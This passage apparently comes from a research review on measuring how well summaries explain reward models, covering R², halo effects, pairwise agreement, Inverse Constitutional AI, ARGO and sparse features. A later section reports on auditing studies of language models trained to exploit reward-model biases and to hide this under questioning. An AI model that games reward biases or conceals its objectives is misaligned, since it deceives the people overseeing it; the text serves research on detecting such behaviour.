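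That figure is easy to compute, and a sensible report would give it next to the R² of the full summary. In the earlier example, length alone explains 90% of the variance, and adding the judge's detail score raises this to 95%. The 5-point gain badly understates the role of detail, which was all that the reward depended on, because any variance that length and detail both explain is attributed to length. To divide up that shared part, developers need responses in which length and detail vary independently, which they can make by editing.

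### When the judge lets overall quality in

A summary can also fit well because its objectives all measure the same thing under different names. A judge told to score clarity may give higher marks to a response that is good in other ways. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on it in human raters from as early as 1920. If the reward also rises with overall quality, almost any list of objectives will predict it.

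The effect grows with the length of the list. Suppose the reward is simply overall quality, which makes up a share h of the variance in every objective's scores. The rest is unrelated to the reward and differs from one objective to the next. Then k objectives together have

R² = kh / (kh + 1 − h).

When h is 0.25, one objective explains 25% of the variance, three explain 50% and nine explain 75%. This can happen even when none of the nine wordings is related to the reward.

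High correlations between objectives don't prove that this is happening, since good responses tend to be good in several ways at once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the raw correlations between traits in essay scoring were between 0.48 and 0.79 for twelve judges, much like the 0.54 to 0.74 for trained human raters. The study then removed the part of each score that a statistical model could account for and correlated what was left. The judges' correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 and averaged 0.264, close to the 0.26 or so of the human group with the most halo. Some human raters were close to zero. The judges' halo would raise a summary's R² only if the reward model had learned a similar one, which seems likely to some extent for two language models trained on similar text.

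Other research suggests that scores depend on more than an objective's wording. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, review evidence that judges confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance and often apply their own idea of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers on rating scales, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst, then converted the answers back. A judge that followed the wording would give the same verdicts. On a set of news summaries, GPT-4o-mini, Obj-Disco's usual judge, repeated its scores 90% of the time when the scale stayed the same, but only 65% of the time when it was reversed.

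Narrow objectives may be less affected. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of single sentences from 1 to 7. The models' average ratings were typically within 0.11 points of people's. Errors on individual sentences were larger, particularly for toxicity, the more subjective of the two. A single sentence also leaves little room for a halo effect, unlike a long response with many strengths and weaknesses.

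The usual precaution is to have the judge score one objective at a time. Obj-Disco does this and instructs the judge to disregard every other aspect of the response. Scoring objectives separately stops one score from influencing the next, but the judge still reads the whole response and can form an overall impression of it.

A more direct check is to give the judge objectives that should have no bearing on the reward, such as "would suit a radio broadcast" or "mentions the natural world". The researcher fits as many of these as the real summary contains and compares the two R² values on new data. If the irrelevant list reaches 0.6 and the real one 0.7, most of the fit is not evidence for the wording of the real objectives. Replacing the judge's scores with random numbers is a weaker control, because it detects overfitting but not leakage. Truly irrelevant objectives are hard to find, since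 a reward model might give higher scores to a radio-friendly style. Chen and colleagues don't include a control with irrelevant objectives among their published ablations. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a related question, whether the verdict can be predicted from the text of a rubric without the response.

### Luck in the search, and differences between runs

Methods that search for objectives can also fit well by chance. Suppose a search tests 18 objectives on 100 responses, and none of the objectives is related to the reward. On average, each will explain about 1% of the variance in the reward, but the best of the 18 will typically explain about 4%, and the best of 1,000 would explain about 11%.

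Obj-Disco considers up to 18 candidate objectives in each round and chooses among them by their error on the checkpoint that Chen and colleagues call held out. That checkpoint is therefore a fair test of the weights but not of the choice of objectives. The checkpoints in a trajectory also answer the same prompts, so an objective that happens to match the high-reward prompts early in training will probably match them at the end too. For both reasons, the error on the last checkpoint is probably too low, though it's hard to say by how much.

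The remedy is a third set of prompts that the search doesn't use. Chen and colleagues use separate test prompts for Model-Fit, their headline retraining measure, so this problem affects Obj-Error more. But new prompts can't fix a confounder like length, because the correlation will usually be in the new data too.

Repeating the search shows how much of a summary depends on chance. Chen and colleagues report the results of four runs on the small helpfulness reward model described earlier.

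| Run | Detail | Length or repetition | Harm and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specific, clear practical advice (0.35) | Longer, wordier responses (0.27) | More permissive about illegal or unethical acts (0.08) |
| 2 | Informative and detailed (0.71) | none | More explicit personal or sensitive details (0.11) |
| 3 | Informative, in-depth detail (0.33) | none | Less endorsement of illegal or harmful activities (0.03); more biased language (0.10) |
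| 4 | Specific and detailed (0.78) | Wordy, repetitive refusals or disclaimers (0.03) | More ethical and safety filtering (0.00) |

Detail ranks first in all four runs, so that finding looks solid, but its weight ranges from 0.33 to 0.78. Part of the difference could come from length. Detail and length have a combined weight of 0.62 in run 1, while detail alone has 0.71 in run 2, as one would expect if the two objectives rise and fall together. This doesn't explain run 3, where detail has a weight of 0.33 and length isn't listed.

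The safety objectives are less consistent. Run 1 suggests the reward favours permissiveness about illegal acts, and run 3 suggests it favours less endorsement of them. Both could be true of a policy that discusses crimes more freely without recommending them, but a safety reviewer who saw only run 1 would get a very different impression from one who saw only run 3. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that runs can produce different objectives.

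They also ran the search 34 times and had a language model flag clearly harmful objectives. It flagged at least one in 58.8% of runs. If runs are independent, a single run has a 41% chance of finding none, and three runs have a 7% chance. Repeated runs are therefore worthwhile for anyone looking for unwanted incentives, although each extra run may also turn up a spurious one.

Obj-Disco searches where the current summary fits worst, which seems to help. When Chen and colleagues used random prompts instead, the share of runs with a flagged objective fell to 32.4%, though the evidence for a difference is only suggestive (p = 0.051). They think the method works partly because it finds objectives that are less correlated with one another. That makes sense, because once a summary includes detail, another objective that means nearly the same thing explains little of the remaining error. The search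 can still go wrong if it finds length first and the judge's detail scores are noisy, as in the earlier example.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a summary is correct either. A variant of Obj-Disco that compares only the first and last checkpoints gave the detail objective a weight between 0.75 and 0.90 in all four of its printed runs, far steadier than the full method. But by Chen and colleagues' count, it found harmful incentives in only one of those runs, while the full method found them in three of four.

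A difference between two reward models' summaries also means little unless it is clearly larger than the difference between two runs on the same model. Chen and colleagues ran Obj-Disco three times on each of three models and concluded that the larger of two Skywork models trains a policy to refuse harmful requests, while the smaller one trains it to hedge. That conclusion may be right, but four runs on a single reward model gave safety objectives that differ at least as much.

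## Agreement with the target on pairs of responses

Explained variance requires a score for every response, but people who label data usually just pick the better of two. Researchers explaining these choices therefore check whether a summary predicts them. They use the same test on reward models, partly because comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels any offset the prompt adds to both scores. A summary therefore can't do well just by predicting which prompts have high rewards.

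### Three measures for pairs

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs on which the summary prefers the same response as the target. Guessing gets 50%.

The other two measures need a number from the summary for each pair, such as the probability q that response A is better than response B. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a random pair where the target prefers A has a higher q than a random pair where it prefers B. Guessing gets 0.5, and 1 means that q separates the two kinds of pairs perfectly.

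The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which developers also use to limit how far a policy drifts, can compare the summary's probability with the target's. If the target gives A a probability of p, then

KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This measure is zero when p and q are equal, and it grows without limit as the probability the summary assigns to the wrong answer approaches 1. Researchers average it over all the pairs.

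The table applies the three measures to four made-up pairs and four summaries. The entries for each pair are probabilities that A is better.

| | Reward model | Wrong on close calls | Wrong on clear cases | Too cautious | Leans towards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Pair 2 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Pair 3 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
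| Pair 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Agreement | | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| AUC | | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average KL | | 0.002 | 1.32 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Plain agreement counts a near-tie as much as a clear preference, so a summary that gets only the close calls wrong can score the same 50% as one that gets only the clear cases wrong. AUC does not depend on the size of the margins or on a constant bias towards the first or second response. Such a bias is a concern because judges often favour whichever response they see first.

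KL detects all of these faults, but it penalizes caution heavily. A summary that gave 50% for every pair would have an average KL of 0.25. The cautious summary's average KL is only slightly lower, even though it picks the right response every time.

KL is also insensitive to errors when the gaps between scores are large. If the reward model scores A 12 points higher and the summary predicts a gap of only 6, both probabilities are above 99.7% and the KL is about 0.002. Yet the summary has halved the difference in reward, which would matter in reinforcement learning. Gaps of this size are realistic for models with widely spaced scores, such as Skywork.

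For best-of-n, a mistake on a near-tie loses almost no reward, so agreement is more informative when reported separately for small and large margins. Agreement also depends on which pairs are used. Landesberg's judge did far better on pairs with a deliberately unhelpful response than on ordinary ones.

### Inverse Constitutional AI and the judge without principles

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this backwards. They start from people's choices and look for the principles that best lead a judge to repeat them:

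choose c to maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c.

p_o stands for the original choices, and p_M(c) stands for the choices the judge M makes when its prompt contains the constitution c. The search has five steps.

1. A language model reads one labelled pair at a time and proposes short rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It does this with two prompts, one of which asks for rules that pick out bad responses.
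2. A program groups similar rules using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
3. It keeps one random rule from each group.
4. A judge applies each remaining rule to every pair and answers A, B or "not relevant".
5. The program drops rules that don't help to reproduce the choices, as well as rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones and keeps the top n, usually five.

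The ranking depends on both accuracy and coverage. Findeis and colleagues tested possible biases on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs with four human labels each. A rule favouring numbered lists applied to only 12.2% of the pairs and was right on 73.4% of those. A rule favouring overly long responses applied to 80.4% and was right on 52.2% of those. Per 100 pairs in the set, the list rule gives about 5.7 more right answers than wrong ones, and the length rule about 3.5. On their Chatbot Arena data, the length rule ranks higher.

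After the search, the judge reads the whole constitution and chooses one response from each new pair. The rules have no weights, so the judge decides how to combine them.

A modern language model often picks the response people prefer even without being given any principles, so high agreement in this final test doesn't show that the principles are right. As a control, Findeis and colleagues used a default judge, which is asked to pick the better response with no principles in its prompt. After a trial on synthetic data, they ran both judges on AlpacaEval, using the majority of the four labels for each pair. They then flipped every label, so that the "preferred" response was the one people had rejected. The results below are for GPT-4o, averaged over six runs.

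| Labels | Test pairs | No principles | With principles | No principles, choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65 | 72.6% | 68.5% | 28.0% |
| Flipped | 65 | 26.9% | 66.4% | 72.3% |
| Flipped | 324 | 33.8% | 61.5% | about 66% |

On the ordinary labels, the constitution lowered the judge's agreement by four points, to 68.5%. Someone who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that the five principles explained more than two-thirds of people's choices. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the constitution interferes with GPT-4o's own more detailed model of what people like.

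The flipped labels are a better test because the judge's own preferences lower its agreement with them. In the larger run, the principles raised agreement from 34% to 61% on pairs the search had not used, so they changed the judge's choices.

It is less clear that each principle names a separate reason for those choices. Reversing the default judge's choices gives 72.3% on the smaller run, more than the constitution does. On the larger run it would give about 66%, if we subtract 33.8% from 100%. The single instruction "pick the worse response" might therefore have worked as well as the five principles. Findeis and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that a few contrary principles put the model into an "opposite persona", which then determines its choices on pairs the principles don't cover. Leaving duplicate principles in the list raised agreement from 66.4% to 70.0%, which is consistent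 with this.

The result also depends on which model reads the constitution. With GPT-4o's constitutions, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 39.5% of the flipped labels in the smaller test, barely more than the 35.9% it matched without them. In another test using one good constitution, GPT-4o reached 70.0% agreement, while Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku reached about 59%.

Flipping every label is artificial. A more natural test uses people whose preferences differ from the judge's in a particular way. Findeis and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices, which has separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. Constitutions built from 100 pairs beat the default judge on 1,000 new pairs from the same part but did not transfer well to the other. Swapping constitutions between the parts is a useful control, since a constitution that worked equally well for both would probably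 just describe good answers in general.

They also swapped constitutions between two groups of raters in PRISM, a collection of conversations on controversial topics. For one group, the judge matched 58.3% of choices when given no principles, 77.2% when given the group's own constitution and 50.0% when given the other group's. This is limited evidence because the test used the same 30 pairs as the search for principles, and the preferred response in all 30 came from the same model, Mistral-7b. The principles mostly favour concise answers. Concision may be a reason for the group's choices or only a way to recognise Mistral's style.

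Findeis and colleagues warn that quite different constitutions can fit the same data equally well. On the ordinary AlpacaEval labels, only three of six runs produced a principle favouring wordy or redundant responses.

### The cap set by noisy labels

People disagree with one another, which limits how well any summary can match their individual choices. Suppose a share m of raters prefers the more popular response in a pair. Even a perfect predictor can only pick that response, so it matches a random rater's choice with probability m. Two random raters agree with each other with probability

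m² + (1 − m)².

For InstructGPT's contractors, who agreed on 72.6% of pairs, this gives the cap of 84% mentioned earlier, but only if every pair was equally hard. If the raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the cap is only 73%. OpenAI's reward models matched 72.4% of their own labellers' choices, so they may have been almost at the cap or about 11 points below it. Several labels for each pair would help to distinguish these cases, and majority votes, like those Findeis and colleagues used, raise the cap.

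Some of the disagreement is not random. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues cite sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered without holding a real opinion, built preferences on the spot from contextual cues or read the same question differently. A summary could capture the effects of some of these cues. Its agreement would then rise because it described how people respond to a labelling task, not what they value.

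Agreement with a fixed reward model has no such cap. An exact copy would reach 100% agreement and a KL divergence of zero, so any disagreement comes from an error in the summary or in the judge that applies it.

### ARGO's rubrics

This difference is important for understanding ARGO, the OpenAI method that Sodhi and colleagues published in March 2026. ARGO searches for the rubric that minimises

the average of KL( rm(A > B | x), llm(A > B | x, rubric) ),

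where rm is the reward model's probability that A beats B for prompt x, and llm is the probability from a judge that follows the rubric. The judge is a reasoning model that stays fixed throughout. A second language model writes the rubrics and learns by reinforcement learning, in a loop of four steps.

1. The writer produces candidate rubrics, each with criteria, descriptions and a scoring scheme.
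2. The judge applies each rubric to the training pairs, and the program scores the rubric by how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
3. A reinforcement learning update makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. The system reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the writer's prompt to include what worked and what didn't.

Because the search uses KL, a rubric is penalized only slightly for picking the wrong response when the reward model and the judge both rate the pair as nearly tied. But the accuracy figures given earlier measure plain agreement, which counts every wrong choice equally. On held-out pairs, agreement was about 76% for rubrics trained on the reward model's outputs and about 64% for rubrics trained on users' raw labels. These figures don't show whether the 24% of pairs that the first group got wrong were mostly near-ties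 or included serious mistakes.

The 12-point gap has two possible explanations, depending on which labels the researchers used to score the rubrics. They define accuracy as agreement with the original reward model, but they don't say whether the 64% figure uses this definition.

If they scored both sets of rubrics against the reward model, the gap reflects a real difference between the rubrics. Their explanation that the reward model smooths out noise in the labels would then make sense. The reward model also gives a probability for each pair, while a raw label only records which response won.

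If they instead scored the second set against raw labels, the rubrics could be equally good. Suppose the reward model matches 72.4% of raw labels, as OpenAI's earlier ones did, and a rubric matches the reward model on 76% of pairs. If the rubric's errors are unrelated to the noise in the labels, it will match the raw labels on

0.76 × 0.724 + 0.24 × 0.276 ≈ 62%

of pairs, and on somewhat more if its errors are mostly on close calls. A drop from 76% to 64% is therefore about what one would expect from changing the test labels alone. Scoring both sets of rubrics against both kinds of label would settle the question.

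Sodhi and colleagues also don't report how often the judge agrees with the reward model when it has no rubric. A strong reasoning model might reach 65% or 70% from its own preferences, in which case the rubric would account for much less of the agreement. Agreement did rise during training, so the later rubrics clearly contribute something that the earlier ones didn't. But the later rubrics also leave most of the combining to the judge, which gives its own preferences more influence.

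Similar caution applies to the comparison between ordinary users and experts. The rubric for ordinary users favours confident answers that accept the user's premise, while the one for experts favours short refusals and penalises false claims such as "email sent". But the two groups saw different prompts and responses, and Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for some of the difference. Running both reward models on the same pairs would separate the effect of the raters' preferences from the effect of the material they rated.

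### Sparse features and the share of a black box's gain

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) learns features from the embeddings of the two responses instead of asking a language model to guess why people chose one. It subtracts one response's embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild this difference from 32 features, of which only about four are active for any one pair. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of it and negative when B does.

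GPT-5 names each feature after reading five pairs in which it is strong, and a smaller model checks the name on other pairs. To find out whether people like a feature, the researchers fit

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. The weight β therefore describes the feature's effect between responses of equal length. On data from Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's predicted chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31.

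Movva and colleagues note that these weights describe correlations, which may not be causal. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, mentioning sustainability was associated with a 34-point lower chance of winning. The examples suggest that people disliked hearing about sustainability when they had asked for something else, such as an elegant outfit for a formal event. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the raters were politically in the centre or on the left. A feature that describes only the response can't capture whether the response fits the request.

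To test the features together, the researchers used them to predict people's choices. They compared the result with a regression on the full embeddings and with a reward model they trained from Llama 3.2, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the AUCs, and its last column divides the features' gain over guessing by the reward model's:

share of gain = (AUC of the features − 0.5) / (AUC of the reward model − 0.5).

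| Dataset | Sparse features | Embeddings | Reward model | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The average AUCs of 0.672 and 0.766 give a share of 0.172 / 0.266, or 65%, but Movva and colleagues report 67%, evidently because they averaged the shares for the five datasets. The same method reproduces their other headline figure, that the features achieve 84% of the embeddings' gain, whereas dividing the averages would give 85%. Both methods are valid, and the difference is small. The range from 30% to 93% is more informative than either average.

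HH-RLHF is probably hard because the right response depends so much on the request. Refusing is good when someone asks for help with a crime but not when they ask for a recipe, and the features describe only the responses. When Movva and colleagues added interactions between prompt and response to the embeddings, the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674. Using more features, up to 128, did not improve the average AUC across their datasets.

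These AUCs measure how well the features' numerical values predict choices, so they don't test the descriptions. The regression seems to use all 32 features, though on average only about 20 had a description that passed the check. A reader who scored responses using the descriptions would probably predict people's choices less well. The regression also appears to have no separate length term, so some features may predict choices because they correlate with length.

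The same issue affects a comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI. Movva and colleagues took the top ten features from each method on five datasets and counted how many had a statistically significant weight. Their own method had 43 out of 50, and Inverse Constitutional AI had 28. When they put both sets of features into the same regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21. But a judge scored the Inverse Constitutional AI features from their wording, while the sparse features seem to have kept the autoencoder's exact values, so vague descriptions would have lowered only the Inverse Constitutional AI count. Movva and colleagues regard the methods as complementary, since theirs finds more specific patterns and Inverse Constitutional AI finds broader principles.

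An AUC is not directly comparable to an agreement rate such as ARGO's 76%. On Community Alignment, for example, the reward model has an AUC of 0.769 but picks the preferred response in only 68.6% of pairs.

### When the ceiling is too low

Dividing by a black box's gain helps when the labels are noisy. If 20% of the labels flip at random, every predictor's expected gain in AUC shrinks to 60% of what it was, so the features' share of the reward model's gain stays the same. A raw AUC of 0.67 is hard to interpret without knowing how noisy the labels are, and the share partly solves this.

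This ratio works as a summary only if the black box is close to the best possible predictor. A weak black box makes the denominator too small and the ratio too high. On HH-RLHF, the features achieve 30% of the reward model's gain but 59% of the embeddings' gain, although the features' predictions are the same in both cases.

In the tests of Inverse Constitutional AI, Findeis and colleagues fine-tuned PairRM, a small reward model with 400 million parameters, on the flipped AlpacaEval labels. In the larger run, it matched exactly 50% of the test labels. Using PairRM as the ceiling would mean dividing the constitution's gain of 11.5 points by zero.

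Movva and colleagues checked whether their reward model was too small. On Community Alignment, their largest dataset, a version with 8 billion parameters picked the preferred response in 68.7% of pairs, compared with 68.6% for the 3-billion version. This is reassuring, but both models are small by current standards and come from the same family. A much stronger model might find patterns in the Chatbot Arena data that the features and the small reward model both miss, which would lower the 93%.

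The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because correctness might dominate people's choices on these questions and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. That is reasonable for a study of subjective preferences, but the 67% doesn't apply to a reward model's behaviour on all the prompts a chatbot receives.

The share of gain doesn't measure fidelity to the black box, even when the black box is strong. Suppose a summary and a reward model each match people's choices on 70% of pairs. They could make the same mistakes and agree on every pair, or make entirely different ones and agree on only 40%. The share of gain would be 100% in both cases. To measure how well the features explain the reward model, researchers would have to use them to predict its choices, which would also remove the noise in the human labels.

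## Tests where the right objectives are known or suspected

Neither R² nor pairwise agreement shows whether a summary lists the objectives that the reward depends on. To check that, researchers need a reward whose objectives they already know. The simplest way to get one is to write a short list of objectives and build a reward from it. They then run an explanation method on the reward, without giving it the list, and compare the resulting summary with the list.

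### Recall and precision

Two fractions describe the result:

recall = planted objectives that appear in the summary / all planted objectives

precision = objectives in the summary that match a planted one / all objectives in the summary

Suppose a reward depends on accuracy, politeness and brevity, and a summary lists accuracy, politeness and humour. Recall and precision are both two-thirds. If brevity hardly varies among the responses, R² could still be 0.97.

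A recall figure needs a baseline from random features, because a lenient judge can match almost anything. Movva and colleagues measured this leniency using the reasons that raters in Community Alignment wrote for their choices. The method was not given these reasons. For 5,000 pairs, a language model checked whether the rater's reason matched any of the roughly four features active in the pair. It found a match for 60.4% of pairs, and for 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random features that were not active in the pair.

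### Rewards built from judge prompts

Chen and colleagues planted three objectives in each of two tasks. The objectives were thoroughness, clarity and family-friendly language for summaries of Reddit posts, and thoroughness, ethics and clarity for dialogue. A judge scored each response on all three, and the reward was the unweighted average. They evaluated the results mainly by retraining a policy, so they give no recall rate over many runs. But they print one list that Obj-Disco produced for the dialogue task when they asked it for five objectives, although they had planted only three.

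| Objective found | Planted objective it matches |
|---|---|
| Enhance response completeness and detail | Thoroughness |
| Minimize inappropriate or harmful suggestions | Ethics |
| Improve clarity and precision in explanations | Clarity |
| Strengthen empathetic engagement with users | none |
| Enhance engagement through personalized follow-up questions | none |

Recall is 100% and precision is 60%. Chen and colleagues describe the last two objectives as related or narrower ones that the search adds to reduce the remaining error. But empathy isn't obviously a narrower form of thoroughness, ethics or clarity, and a user who didn't know the true list might conclude that the reward favours it. Weights might have shown that the extra objectives have little effect, but the printed list doesn't include them.

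The perfect recall is also less impressive because the prompt for the proposer model includes three example objectives close to the three planted ones: "Minimize harmful content", "Increase specificity of details in response" and "Improve clarity and coherence". The proposer could have returned versions of these examples without learning anything from the responses, and the search would have kept them because they fit. The competing methods use much the same prompt, so this probably inflates recall for all the methods without obviously favouring Obj-Disco. Planting objectives unrelated to the examples would avoid the problem.

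Findeis and colleagues tested Inverse Constitutional AI on three datasets they made, each with three principles and ten pairs per principle.

| Dataset | Planted principles | Effect of the constitution on GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | Cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon over raspberry ice cream | clear rise |
| Aligned | Truthful over false, helpful over useless, polite over impolite | stays high, varies more between runs |
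| Unaligned | The aligned choices reversed | clear rise |

The orthogonal data give the cleanest test. A language model isn't strongly biased for or against lemon ice cream, so if its agreement rises, the constitution must have supplied the information. On the aligned data, the judge agrees with the labels even without a constitution. Findeis and colleagues report that the principles their method found often closely match the planted ones, but they judged this by reading them and didn't calculate recall. Each pair also illustrates only one principle, which makes the data easier than real choices, where several considerations often conflict.

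All these tests favour methods whose assumptions about the reward's form match the planted reward. Chen and colleagues planted a weighted sum of judge scores, which is the form Obj-Disco searches for. A trained reward model may also contain thresholds, interactions and patterns that no short phrase describes, and success on the planted reward doesn't show that a method can handle them.

Chen and colleagues used a more realistic target, a 4-billion-parameter reward model that they trained on a single dimension of an existing preference dataset. Raters were asked to choose the response that was "friendly, witty, funny, and humorous, like a close friend". The intended objective is known, but the network had to learn it from examples and may have learned something else, such as to reward exclamation marks. If a summary of this model left out humour, the summary might be wrong, or it might accurately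 describe a model that had not learned to reward humour. Removing a joke from a response and checking whether the score falls would help to distinguish the two cases.

Researchers can also plant a signal in the data. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, added a footnote mark to 55% of the jokes that people had liked and 15% of those they had not. Their checks for spurious features caught this and their other planted signals every time. But the mark alone would predict which jokes people liked with an AUC of 0.70, while the best genuine criterion they found for votes on Reddit jokes had an AUC of 0.61. Catching such a strong signal is little evidence of how likely the checks are to catch a weak one.

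### Models trained on dozens of hidden biases

Harder tests use models with many hidden objectives, or with one that the model has learned not to admit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit supposed biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 in three stages.

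1. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases, for example that reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate.
2. They sampled several answers to each prompt, scored each answer by how many applicable biases it exploited, and trained the model to prefer the high-scoring ones. They kept five biases out of this stage.
3. They trained it not to reveal any of this under questioning.

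The model also exploited the five missing biases, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits. After the third stage, automated questioning almost never got it to mention reward model biases. Two less direct methods also failed. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other has it continue a text about a misbehaving assistant. Marks and colleagues had some success with both on the original model.

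Looking inside the model was more promising. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split its internal activity into features and examined the 20 most active. One was active where the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, all of which are planted biases. But it was also active on chemistry terms, and the researchers already knew which biases to look for, so they are unsure whether it would have helped someone who didn't.

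*Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens whose scores fine-tuning has changed. On a model with the same 52 biases, its top tokens included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI". "AI" points to what all the biases have in common. "Kotlin" corresponds to a planted belief that reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin code. Whether "Kotlin" counts as a match depends on the referee, because the token identifies the subject of the bias but not the behaviour or its direction.

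These test beds hide objectives in a policy, but the summaries in question describe a reward. The second stage of the replication does contain a suitable reward, a count of exploited biases with 46 objectives that each apply to only some prompts. Running Obj-Disco on this reward would be a much harder test than recovering three objectives that affect every response equally.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test repeatable in *AuditBench* by training 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An investigating agent questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The run succeeds if a language model judges any of the ten to be right, even if the other nine are wrong. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best tool, which has a second model write varied texts for the investigated model to continue.

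Results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The same tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but it helped far less with models that had learned from demonstrations. A reward model learns from examples of preferred responses, which is closer to learning from demonstrations. Success also depended on which behaviour was planted. Using chat alone, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and excessive deference to users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from an automated tester, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Average recall would hide these differences in what each approach misses.

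### Estimating what a search has missed

Nobody has a full list of the objectives in a real reward model. Researchers can check a summary against biases they already suspect, including those identified in studies such as *One Bias After Another* (2026), which tests five reward models for several kinds of bias. But this check can't reveal an objective that nobody has thought of.

Spangher and colleagues estimate the value of the missing criteria with capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population from how often they catch the same animals again. If a search keeps proposing criteria it has already found, few are probably left. Their bound is

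value of missing criteria ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ) + an allowance for rare, valuable criteria.

G is the improvement in AUC from the latest search round, and μ is the share of that round's proposals that are new. If the round raised the AUC by 0.01 and 20% of its proposals were new, the first term is 0.0025. This term assumes that the search finds valuable criteria first, so the formula needs the allowance.

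For Reddit votes on short stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated limit is 0.668. A model trained on the full text of the stories reached 0.79, or about 0.73 at the limit after corrections for spurious features. More criteria of the same kind would therefore close little of the gap.

The estimate covers only criteria that the same search might eventually propose. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often gives a response a higher score if it has three spaces between words. The search found this by luck, when a typo in one sampled response led it from spelling mistakes to doubled words and then to extra spaces. Without that typo, the search might have stopped producing new proposals before reaching this bias, and the estimate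 would have looked reassuring.

### Why variance can hide an important objective

Missing criteria that add little to the AUC or R² may still matter. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of responses and raises the reward by d whenever it occurs, independently of everything else, it contributes

p(1 − p)d²

to the variance of the reward. Take a behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses and raises the reward by 3 points, when the total variance is 4. It contributes 0.01 × 0.99 × 9 ≈ 0.09, or about 2.2% of the total. A summary with an R² of 0.95 leaves 5% unexplained, so it could omit two such behaviours. If the same behaviour occurred in half of all responses, it would account for 56% of the variance, even though the reward for each occurrence would be no larger.

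Optimisation makes rare behaviours more common if they are rewarded. A 3-point bonus here is 1.5 standard deviations, enough to lift an average response above about 93% of the others. If rewards are otherwise normally distributed, best-of-16 selection would raise the behaviour's frequency from 1% to about 7%, which someone who relied on the summary would not expect.

Movva and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting frequency and effect separately. In PRISM, answering a question about abortion with substantive information raises a response's chance of winning by 11 points, but this occurs in only 4% of the data. A neutral, formal tone raises the chance by 9 points and occurs in 10%. By the formula above, tone accounts for about one and a half times as much variance.

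An objective can also matter on one kind of prompt and be irrelevant on others. Wang and colleagues, who found the triple-space bias, measured how much Skywork-V2-8B favours lists. The average effect was 0.02 points over a broad mixture of prompts but 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides. A summary fitted to the broad mixture could omit lists with almost no loss in R².

### Obj-Disco's search for unwanted incentives

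Chen and colleagues' main safety test concerns an objective of this sort. They used the small helpfulness reward model described earlier to train a policy on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where many users ask for something harmful. A reward for helpfulness alone might encourage the policy to help them. The researchers ran five alternatives 34 times each, matching the 34 runs of Obj-Disco mentioned earlier. GPT-4.1-mini flagged the harmful objectives.

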